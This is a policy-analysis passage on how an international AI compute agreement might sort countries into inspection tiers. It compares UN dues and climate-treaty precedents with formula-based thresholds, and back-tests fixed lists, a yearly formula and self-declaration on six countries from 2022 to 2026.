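Both schemes leave the calculation to experts and the final decision to governments. An AI agreement could do the same, as long as no government can edit the experts' figures. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China vetoes. If those vetoes covered tier figures, either country could keep an ally in a lower tier.

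The agency should use a measure it can obtain for every country. The Committee on Contributions has accepted for decades that disposable income, which includes money migrants send home, would in theory be a better measure of ability to pay than GNI. It still uses GNI because, by June 2024, only 65 members had supplied disposable-income figures for 2022. An AI agency could likewise start with chip counts and add measures of how countries use the chips once it had reliable data.

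The AI agency would also need the power to estimate missing data. When a government does not answer the UN's questionnaire on national income, UN statisticians estimate the figure from other sources. Without a similar power, the agency could not change the tier of a country that stopped reporting.

Some figures will be available but misleading. The Committee on Contributions uses numerical tests to find exchange rates that distort a country's income. In 2024 the tests flagged seven countries, and the committee replaced the exchange rates of three of them, Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela, though one member disagreed about Iran. Tests like these limit judgement to a few cases. An AI agency could, for instance, examine any country whose reported compute changed by more than half in one quarter, and accept the other reports unless it had evidence against them.

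### How long to wait between reviews

Income per head rarely doubles in three years, so a three-year review suits the UN schemes. AI compute grows much faster. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 finding in *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023. At a constant rate, it would grow by a factor of 2.5ᵗ or 6ᵗ over *t* years.

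| Time between reviews | Growth at 2.5-fold a year | Growth at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 1 year | 2.5-fold | 6-fold |
| 3 years | 16-fold | 216-fold |
| 6 years | 244-fold | About 47,000-fold |

The UNFCCC's parties gave themselves six years, from 1992 to the end of 1998, to review their lists. If an AI agreement waited as long, quarterly chip sales would grow roughly 240-fold in the meantime. If sales kept growing steadily, the world's total stock of AI compute would eventually grow at about the same rate. The table assumes no effective limits on chips, and a strict agreement could slow the growth of both.

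Drafters could also choose the interval between reviews by deciding how much growth they are willing to miss. If they accept growth by a factor of *F*, the longest interval is ln *F* ÷ ln 2.5 years, which is nine months for a doubling and 18 months for a fourfold increase.

For tiers, the important rate is how fast one country grows relative to the others. A country with 0.25% of world compute whose share doubled every year would reach 2% after three years and 16% after six. With annual reviews, the parties would notice its growth close to a 2% threshold, but with a review only every six years, it would already be one of the world's largest AI powers while still in the lower tier.

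Several members of the Committee on Contributions want to recalculate UN dues every year, an idea the committee first considered in 1997. They argue that annual recalculation would use the latest data, help countries hit by wars or disasters, and replace large jumps with smaller ones. Many others object that dues would be harder for governments to predict and that the General Assembly would have to approve a scale every year.

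These are good objections to annual changes in payments, but they are much weaker for inspections, which governments do not have to budget for years in advance. An AI agreement could update chip figures and inspection duties every quarter and leave payments fixed for two or three years. Quarterly updates would be practical only if governments did not have to approve each one.

### A share of the world total or a fixed amount

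A relative threshold is a percentage of world compute, while an absolute threshold is a set amount. The table starts both at 2% of today's total and assumes world compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Years from now | Absolute threshold, as a share of world compute | Relative threshold, compared with its level today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 0.13% | 16 times |
| 6 | 0.008% | 244 times |

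Under the absolute threshold, more and more countries would enter the upper tier, until it included almost any country with a modern data centre. A country with a steady 1.5% share would stay in the lower tier under the relative threshold, even as its compute grew 244-fold.

The UN's dues show the same effect. Step 3 uses the world average income as its threshold, which rose from $4,851 in the 2001–2003 scale to $11,685 in the 2024 calculation. The number of countries that got a reduction hardly changed, going from 132 to 130. Some members of the Committee on Contributions defend the moving average, saying it reflects economic reality. Others complain that almost a third of the relief now goes to upper-middle-income countries. The committee has considered raising the threshold only with inflation, so that a country's position would no longer depend on other countries' incomes.

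Relative thresholds also make a country's tier depend on what other countries do. A country can drop a tier because the leading countries expanded, as with a relative line for training runs, or move up because another country hid chips. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and one government conceals 20 of them. A country with 1.7 units then appears to have 2.1% of the total, which would put it over a 2% threshold.

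Absolute thresholds have a simpler weakness, which is that they depend on the unit chosen. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of the TPUs made with Broadcom, a family of AI chips, rose by about 65% in number but doubled in computing power, according to Epoch AI. The roughly 800,000 chips shipped had the computing power of two million H100s. If the inspection threshold were 10,000 chips of any kind, a country could buy 10,000 of these TPUs and have the computing power of 25,000 H100s. Drafters should therefore state the threshold in H100-equivalents.

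A country could enter the inspection tier when it passed either a fixed amount or 2% of the world total. The fixed amount would cover dangerous capability, and the percentage would catch large powers if the fixed amount were set too high. Eligibility for benefits could depend only on a country's share of the world total.

### Two thresholds and a four-quarter average

If a single threshold separated two tiers, a country close to it might change tier several times in two years, and inspectors would arrive, leave and have to return. The UN's least developed country category avoids this with separate thresholds for joining and leaving, and an AI agreement could do the same for shares of world compute. For example, a country could move up when its average share over four quarters reaches 2%, and move down only when that average falls to 1%.

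| Quarter | Share (%) | Four-quarter average (%) | Tier with one 2% threshold, no averaging | Tier with two thresholds and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | – | Lower | Lower |
| 2 | 1.9 | – | Lower | Lower |
| 3 | 2.3 | – | Upper | Lower |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.1 | Upper | Upper |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.15 | Lower | Upper |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | Lower | Upper |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1.8 | Lower | Upper |
| 8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Lower | Upper |

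The country moves up in the fourth quarter, when its average is (1.6 + 1.9 + 2.3 + 2.6) ÷ 4 = 2.1%. It stays in the upper tier when it later falls to 1.4%, and would stay there even if it remained at 1.4% for years.

Averaging delays the response to a real increase. If a country's share doubles every year, its average reaches 2% about four months after its actual share does, when the share is about 2.5%. The average takes longer to fully reflect a sudden jump. If a country with no AI chips opened a site with 5% of world compute, its average would be 1.25% in that quarter and 2.5% in the next. An extra clause could move a country up at once when its share passed 4% in any quarter.

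Because of the gap between the thresholds, the rules also treat similar countries differently. A country that has fallen to 1.4% keeps its inspectors, while one that has risen to 1.4% has none. This is probably worth accepting for inspections, because a country that recently had more compute may still have the staff, buildings and hidden chips to expand again. It is harder to justify for payments, which should follow the current figures.

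The two schemes should differ in which move is easier. Countries leave the least developed group slowly, and a delay mainly lets them keep some benefits for longer. But a slow move into an AI inspection tier would leave a growing capability without inspectors. Moving up should therefore take only a few quarters, while moving down could require two years below the lower threshold.

### Disputes and consent

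Under the UNFCCC, a change to the country lists that reaches a vote needs enough votes in favour to pass. An AI agreement could reverse this default, so that a country would change tiers once the agency published its figures, and the change would stand unless a large majority of governments objected. The WTO has an even stricter rule for dispute rulings, which stand unless every member, including the winner of the dispute, agrees to reject them.

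The default strongly affects how easily a government can avoid moving up a tier. Under the climate treaty, 50 votes are enough to block a change to the lists. If changes took effect unless three-quarters voted against them, blocking one would take 148 votes, and 50 would be enough to protect it.

The country could still challenge the facts. An independent panel might have 60 days to check whether the agency had counted the same chips twice or assigned a data centre to the wrong country. Inspections should continue during the challenge, because a wrong decision could easily be reversed later, but payments could wait for the result. The panel would rule only on the figures, so a country could not argue for an exception because it was still developing.

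Social Watch's *LDCs and Their “Graduation”* notes that the UN needs a country's consent to add it to the least developed group but not to remove it, though the UN takes the country's concerns into account. This is right for a group that offers benefits, because a country should be able to refuse help but not to keep it forever by refusing to leave. In an AI agreement, governments would consent to the rule for moving between tiers when they joined. They could later leave the agreement, but they could not stay in it and reject a particular move.

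The automatic rule would not bind a country powerful enough to leave. If China or the United States disliked a result, its threat to withdraw might persuade most other governments to object. The rule would make such a favour visible, since hundreds of officials would know which governments had voted to overrule the figures. It would work best for the middle-sized powers whose tier might otherwise stay unsettled for years because nobody insisted on a decision.

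### Notice and tapered benefits

Laos had five years' notice, and in 2024 the UN Committee for Development Policy recommended the same for Cambodia, Djibouti and Senegal. Five years would be far too long for AI inspections, because world compute would grow almost 100-fold in that time at the current rate. A country that moved up could instead start reporting immediately, admit inspectors within three months and pay more from the next budget period.

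Poorer countries may need longer to set up an agency or train officials. Cai and Guan recommend that countries with little administrative capacity join AI governance in phases. But a country with 2% of world compute can generally afford officials, so a long phase-in makes more sense for paperwork than for inspections. The agreement should also limit extensions, because Bangladesh's case shows how readily governments grant them. It could allow one extension of up to a year, which would delay only payments and the loss of benefits.

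Countries ask for extensions partly because they lose so much when they move up a tier. Bangladesh's UN dues are a small example. The cap for least developed countries reduces its rate from 0.168% to 0.010%. Without the cap, its dues would be about 17 times as high, rising from about $315,000 to $5.3 million a year at 2024 budget levels.

A tapered benefit shrinks as a country approaches the line between tiers. Suppose a lower-tier country gets $100 million worth of chips a year if it has less than 1% of world compute, and nothing at 2% or more. Between those points, a country with a share of *s*% gets $100 million × (2 − *s*), which is $60 million at 1.4% and $50 million at 1.5%. Growing from 1.4% to 1.5% therefore costs it $10 million a year. A sudden cutoff at 1.5% would cost it the full $100 million, giving it a strong reason to hide a few chips.

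The taper has its own drawback, since a country loses some help with every chip it adds. Spreading the loss over a wider range, say from 1% to 3%, would weaken that disincentive but keep richer countries on the list of recipients for longer.

The taper in UN dues stops too early. The reduction for low income shrinks to zero as a country approaches the world average, but a country just above the average pays a surcharge to help fund the reductions for others. The Committee on Contributions calculates the surcharge at 13.6%, leaving out the effect of the US cap. With the average at $11,473, a country at $11,400 gets a reduction of 0.5% while one at $11,550 pays the surcharge, so a 1% difference in income changes dues by about 14%.

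Before 1979, all countries shared the cost, which made the jump smaller. But some countries just below the average paid more than they gained, so governments changed the rule. In 1986 they also began limiting how much any country's rate could change between scales. The limits created distortions of their own, so governments phased them out, and their effects were gone by the 2001–2003 scale. A taper that reaches zero well before the surcharge begins would avoid both problems.

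Benefits can also shrink over time. Countries that leave the least developed group keep some support for a limited period, which the UN calls a smooth transition. The phase-out can still be disruptive. The United Nations' *Supporting a Confident Transition Beyond LDC Status* (2026) reports that members have set up a working group on it. An AI agreement might guarantee a country two-thirds of its former chip allowance in the first year after it moved up and one-third in the second, even if its share of world compute had jumped past the taper.

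### When the scheme expires

A fixed end date forces governments to review the tiers. The UN scale of assessments for 2025–2027 covers only those three years, so the General Assembly has to adopt another. But governments may fail to agree on a replacement, as happened after Kyoto's second set of targets ended in 2020.

The rule that applies if countries haven't agreed on a renewal by the end date determines who gains from a failure to agree. If all the duties lapsed, countries with heavy duties would have reason to stall. If the last list of countries stayed in force, the scheme would become another fixed list like Annex I, and lower-tier countries would have reason to stall. If every country moved into the top tier, poorer countries would badly need a renewal, and the leading powers could demand concessions in return for it.

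The safest default is probably to keep the formula running. The agency would keep updating each country's figures and moving countries between tiers, but chip allowances and other benefits would stop growing until governments had reviewed the thresholds. Both recipients and upper-tier countries that thought the thresholds were too low would then want a review. The core limit on training should have no end date tied to the tiers, since a dispute over chip allowances should not end the restraint.

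The method would need review only every three years, when governments could change the thresholds or weights. The agency would move countries between tiers every quarter under the existing rules. Any change to the rules would need a majority in each tier, so that neither tier could rewrite them alone.

### The case for fixed categories

A scheme that moves countries between tiers is complicated, and there are serious reasons to prefer a fixed list of names. The most practical is predictability. A company that builds a data centre expects to use it for years, so its investors will want to know which rules will apply. Governments have similar concerns about their budgets, as the debate over annual UN dues shows. A list that isn't based on a measurement also gives countries nothing to manipulate. Under a 2% threshold, a country at 1.9% might rent its next chips abroad or leave them in a warehouse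 to stay below the threshold.

Publishing the formula removes much of the worry about predictability, because a company can calculate how close its host country is to the threshold and see a move coming several quarters ahead. It would be harder to predict when governments will renegotiate an outdated list. A stronger objection is that the formula can be manipulated. Counting chips in storage and chips rented abroad would make manipulation harder but would not eliminate it.

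Consent is a deeper problem. A government that signs a treaty with a fixed list knows what it has accepted, and its parliament can approve those exact duties. Under a formula, the country might owe much more in ten years because of growth that nobody foresaw. Some parliaments would hesitate to approve such an open-ended commitment. The agreement could reassure them by listing every top-tier duty from the start, so that a country would know the most it could ever owe, though not when.

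Governments also fear that rivals will change the thresholds between tiers to target them. If a majority can change a threshold, it can choose a number that catches a particular country but not the majority's own allies. The tests that the United States proposed at the WTO, for example, would have caught India as well as China. A fixed list protects countries from this, and smaller states with few allies may value that protection most.

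Even neutral experts change their rules, as the Committee for Development Policy did in 2023 when it replaced secondary school enrolment with the completion rate for lower secondary school and raised the threshold for leaving on income alone. It said the new indicators left the overall spread of scores around the thresholds unchanged, but an individual country's score could still move. A government would be right to ask for limits on such changes. Besides requiring a majority in each tier to approve them, the agreement could delay any new threshold until the following review, so that it would be harder to predict which countries the threshold would affect when it was set.

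These safeguards reduce the risk from rivals, but a fixed list still protects a country better if it is already in a favourable tier. That protection lasts however much the country changes, so other governments may eventually leave or ignore the agreement. The UNFCCC's members could tolerate outdated lists for decades partly because countries' shares of emissions changed slowly, whereas shares of AI compute can change within a year.

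Fixed categories make the most sense for a short emergency agreement. If a handful of governments wanted to pause frontier training within weeks, naming the countries with inspection duties would be much faster than negotiating a formula. World compute would grow about fourfold in 18 months at the current rate, so the names would probably still be roughly right at the end. But the list should expire on a fixed date, and negotiators should check it again before reusing it in a longer treaty.

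## Trying three tier schemes on real countries, 2022 to 2026

This back-test applies three tier schemes to past data to see how well each would have worked: a fixed list written at the end of 2022, a formula recalculated every year, and self-declaration. The test cases are the United States, China, South Korea, France, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The tiers affect only how closely inspectors watch each country, and the limit on training is the same for all six.

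A drafter at the end of 2022 would have had little evidence for sorting countries into tiers. The United States had introduced broad export controls on advanced chips in October, OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, and few people could say how either would change the ranking of countries.

### What the data show

The computing power of the world's AI chips grew about 60-fold in three years, from the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s at the end of 2022 to 17.1 million at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The split between countries in 2022 is unclear because Epoch AI's records of chip ownership begin that year and are less complete for it than for later years.

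| Country | Share of AI compute acquired since 2022 (%) | Notable models, 2023 → 2025 | Best model's score, mid-2026 (% of leader's) | Private AI investment, 2013–24 total ($bn) | Private AI investment, 2025 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 61 → 50 | 100 | 471 | 285.9 |
| China | About 10 | 15 → 30 | 92 | 119 | 12.4 |
| South Korea | – | – → 5 | 75 | 9 | 1.8 |
| France | – | – → 1 | 67 or less | 11 | 4.4 |
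| India | – | – → – | 67 or less | 11 | 4.1 |
| UAE | – | – → – | 67 or less | 3–4 | Under 1 |

A dash marks a missing figure. The compute shares come from customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The other four countries have no separate figures, and the remaining 18% covers them and the rest of the world.

The model counts for 2023 come from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, and those for 2025 come from Stanford HAI. Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models by hand. A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so a joint project can count for two countries. India and the UAE are missing from Stanford HAI's chart of selected countries, and the back-test assumes that each produced fewer than three.

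Stanford HAI gives investment for 2025 and for 2013–25 as a whole. The baseline column is the difference, which covers 2013–24. This period runs two years past the end of 2022, but it shows roughly which countries had attracted money by then.

The scores are from the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis builds from about ten tests. In June 2026 the best Chinese model scored 56.6 and the best American one 61.4, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). In August the two best South Korean models scored 47 and 42, while a model from the American company Anthropic scored 63, according to Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026). The South Korean scores were the two highest outside the United States and China, so no French, Indian or Emirati model can have scored above 42. American companies have released stronger models since, so the gaps may have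 changed.

The index has no comparable scores for 2022. The closest evidence is that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led Epoch AI's own capability index for about a year. The other five countries therefore started at least about a year behind.

### The assumptions

The results depend on four assumptions:

1. The fixed list puts the United States and China in the upper tier, France and South Korea in the middle, and India and the UAE in the lower tier. France was strong in traditional supercomputing, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. India had attracted about as much private AI money as France, but a drafter used to the climate treaty would probably have grouped it with developing countries.
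2. The formula puts a country in the upper tier if it meets at least two of three conditions: 5% of world AI compute, ten notable models a year, and 3% of world private AI investment. For the middle tier the levels are 1%, three models and 1%.
3. Under self-declaration, governments behave as they have in other treaties. China, India and the UAE call themselves developing countries and choose the lower tier. South Korea and France choose the middle, and the United States can hardly claim to be anywhere but the upper tier.
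4. The correct tier depends on the best model a country's developers have built. A score of at least 85% of the leader's belongs in the upper tier, and at least 70% in the middle.

The formula leaves out the test scores so that they can serve as a separate check on its results. A formula based on the same scores used to check it would be right by definition.

### Where the six countries stand in 2026

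| Country | Correct tier | Fixed list | Yearly formula | Self-declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Upper | Upper | Upper | Upper |
| China | Upper | Upper | Upper | Lower |
| South Korea | Middle | Middle | Lower or middle | Middle |
| France | Lower | Middle | Lower or middle | Middle |
| India | Lower | Lower | Lower or middle | Lower |
| UAE | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |

The formula cannot place three of the six countries. South Korea has enough notable models for the middle tier but only 0.5% of world private investment. France and India have enough investment, at 1.3% and 1.2%, but too few models. The result for all three depends on whether each hosts 1% of world compute. That figure is missing, so their tier would depend on the agency's rule for missing data.

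| Scheme | Countries placed too low | Countries placed too high |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | None | France |
| Fixed list, if the drafter had put China in the middle | China | France |
| Formula, counting missing compute as under 1% | South Korea | None |
| Formula, counting missing compute as over 1% | None | France, India |
| Self-declaration | China | France |
| Self-declaration, if the upper tier brings a council seat that every country wants | None | South Korea, France, India, UAE |

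The fixed list did about as well as the formula, which counts against the expectation that lists age quickly. This is probably because the order of the countries hardly changed, although the amounts grew enormously. The United States took 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% since 2022, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. American private investment was about four times China's in 2013–24 and 23 times in 2025. The climate lists went out of date because countries outside Annex I caught up with those inside it, whereas in AI the leader has so far pulled further ahead in money and chips.

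Four years is also a short test. The 1992 climate lists would probably have passed a four-year test in 1996, when China's emissions per head were still low. And it is easier to write a good list for 2022 when we already know the results for 2026.

South Korea shows how much luck was involved. AIScroll's *South Korea Breaks Into US-China AI Top Tier* quotes the head of the Korean company Upstage as saying, at the end of May 2026, that only American and Chinese models had previously passed 40 on the Intelligence Index. A score of 40 was about 65% of the leader's, below the line for the middle tier. By August the best Korean model had reached 75% of the leader's score. The fixed list was probably wrong about South Korea until last summer, and became right without anyone changing it. A formula updated once a year from test scores could have missed the change for months.

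The errors also differ in importance. Putting France too high means some unnecessary inspections, while putting China too low would exempt from the closest inspections the only developers outside the United States with models near the frontier. Self-declaration and the fixed list with China in the middle make the same number of errors, but self-declaration puts China two tiers too low. China's placement matters more than all the others together, and in December 2022 a reasonable drafter could have expected the new chip controls to hold the country back.

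Moving the line between the upper and middle tiers from 85% to 95% would make China's correct tier uncertain. China is at 92% on the Intelligence Index, which would put it in the middle tier, but Stanford HAI put the American lead at only 2.7% in March 2026, which would put China in the upper tier.

A formula with an absolute threshold would have done much worse. At the end of 2022, 5% of world compute equaled 14,000 H100s. The first phase of one planned Saudi site has 18,000 newer and faster chips. By 2026 all six countries would almost certainly have exceeded 14,000 H100s, including four that do not belong in the upper tier.

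### Why hosted compute understates China

China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, yet its best model in June 2026 was practically level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A formula based only on hosted compute would therefore make China look much weaker than it is. If the upper tier started at 15% of world compute, China would be in the middle tier.

Some hardware evidence makes China look weaker still. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. One of Huawei's data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. But Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so a country with a modest total can still give one or two companies enough to compete. Chinese developers have also become good at getting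 results from fewer operations.

A country's tier can also depend on whether its AI chips are measured by number or by computing power. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% by computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. It would be above a 15% threshold only if the threshold were based on the number of chips.

China's data are hard to check. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treat figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the sector is opaque. The private investment figures also leave out state money. China has 3.6% of the world's private AI investment, just above the formula's 3% line, but Chinese state funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than all the private AI investment Stanford HAI records in China for 2013–25.

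One foreign government can also change China's total compute within months. The US Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Some may never arrive. If all did, and each equalled one H100, they would increase China's end-2025 compute by almost half, and a figure from the previous annual review would be badly out of date.

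### Why hosted compute overstates the Gulf states

The UAE has the opposite problem, because foreign companies will use much of the compute on its territory. G42, an Emirati company, is building a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that American companies will help operate. The campus includes a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. Epoch AI very roughly estimates the cluster's capacity at 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which would be about 5% of world compute if it opened today. A formula based only on hosted compute would move the UAE from the lower tier to the upper tier, even though no Emirati developer would have improved its models.

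*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a Cambridge University study, records separately where companies have their headquarters and where they operate. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four on its territory. Neither a company's headquarters nor its place of operation shows by itself that a government is in control. A host government can cut off electricity or send in inspectors, but it may not be able to tell a foreign company what to train.

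The formula in the back-test never makes this mistake, because the UAE falls short on models and investment. But it would keep the UAE in the lower tier even if the country hosted a fifth of the world's chips, and inspectors would pay little attention to a cluster that could, in principle, do the calculations for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about half a day. The table counts the UAE's tier as correct because it is based on each country's own developers, but that tier would be wrong for inspections, which should follow the chips.

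Planned data centres can distort the count even more. A ranking by the data graphics site Voronoi (2025) put the UAE second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents. The figures apparently come from TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025), which added up Epoch AI's list of clusters. About 22.5 million of the UAE's total belongs to two planned phases of the Abu Dhabi campus. The ranking also gave the United States 39.6 million, more than twice Stanford HAI's estimate for the whole world at the end of 2025. An agency should count only chips that inspectors could visit.

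### Chips that escape the count

Smuggled chips are missing from official figures. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many reached China by the end of 2025. The first starts from indictments and press investigations into chips that left legal supply chains, and adjusts for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the likely sales of each. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because investigators may have found anything from a tenth to four-fifths of the diverted chips.

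China got about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, according to the same report. Its share of world compute at the end of 2025 was about 5.5% without smuggled chips, 8.5% with the central estimate of them and almost 13% with the highest. If the upper-tier line is 5%, China is above it in every case. If the line is 8%, China's tier would depend on the smuggled chips. The central estimate of smuggled chips is about three times the 1% of world compute that the formula requires for the middle tier, so a country could have a middle-tier stock of chips without the agency finding any of it.

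Trade records and site visits can expose some of this. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, one Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has shown where the other 50,000 went. An agency that relied on import records would still count them in the importing country, even if they had left.

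Rented compute is harder to find because no chip crosses a border. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, published in April 2026, leaves out Chinese customers' use of cloud services abroad, which US export rules generally allowed at the time. Ownership records don't solve the problem because most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. An agency would need the rental contracts to find out who controls the compute.

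Looking only for large buildings would also miss most chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's list of more than 60 very large AI data centres, three of them in China, covers only about 27% of the world's AI compute.

### Warning signs to publish every year

An overseer can show where these errors are building up, though it cannot remove them all. Planned data centres are the earliest sign. The large sites together have the power of about 12 million H100s, which implies a world total of about 44 million in July 2026. The table is based on Epoch AI's very rough estimates of each site's size and on the assumption that the world total grows 2.5-fold a year.

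| Country | Planned site | Due | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of world compute in July 2026 (%) | Share in the year it is due (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Reliance, Gujarat | 2027 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| South Korea | Three-gigawatt site in the southwest | 2028 | 5.1 | 12 | 1.9 |
| France | One-gigawatt campus | 2028 | 1.3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| UAE | Full Abu Dhabi campus | 2030 | 20 | 45 | 1.2 |

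Measured against today's world compute, all four sites look big enough to change a country's tier. But by the time they open, each would hold between 0.5% and 2% of the world total, close to the middle-tier line of 1%. If growth in world compute slowed or a project finished early, a host country could end up well above that line. The UAE is a likely place for an early finish, because the Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks it with the United States as the most competitive location for data centres and finds that how quickly a site can get power matters most. More sites are on the way, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11% of world compute by the end of the decade.

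The overseer's annual report should cover at least five signs:

- Countries near a threshold. The report would name every country within a third of a line, and any whose planned sites would take it across. In 2026 this would include China, France and India on investment alone.
- Disagreement between measures. South Korea is in the middle tier by notable models and the lower tier by investment. Cai and Guan give the UAE one of the highest capability grades in the Global South, while the formula puts it at the bottom.
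- Reviews postponed. The report would give the original date of each review and the number of delays. For the climate treaty's second review of duties, that would now be 1998 and 15 sessions in a row.
- Requests to move refused. The report would record who asked, who objected and why. Turkey's four years of negotiation and the American request to reclassify China would both have appeared here.
- Benefits claimed by countries above the line. The report would list each country and the value of what it received. Under the climate treaty, the 20 high-income countries outside Annex I would have been on the list of those still eligible for finance.

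The first two signs can appear before a tier is wrong, while the other three usually mean that governments know about a problem and have not dealt with it. The overseer should therefore be able to publish the report without any government's approval. Otherwise, a country could keep its name out of the report, which would protect it as much as a veto over its own reclassification.
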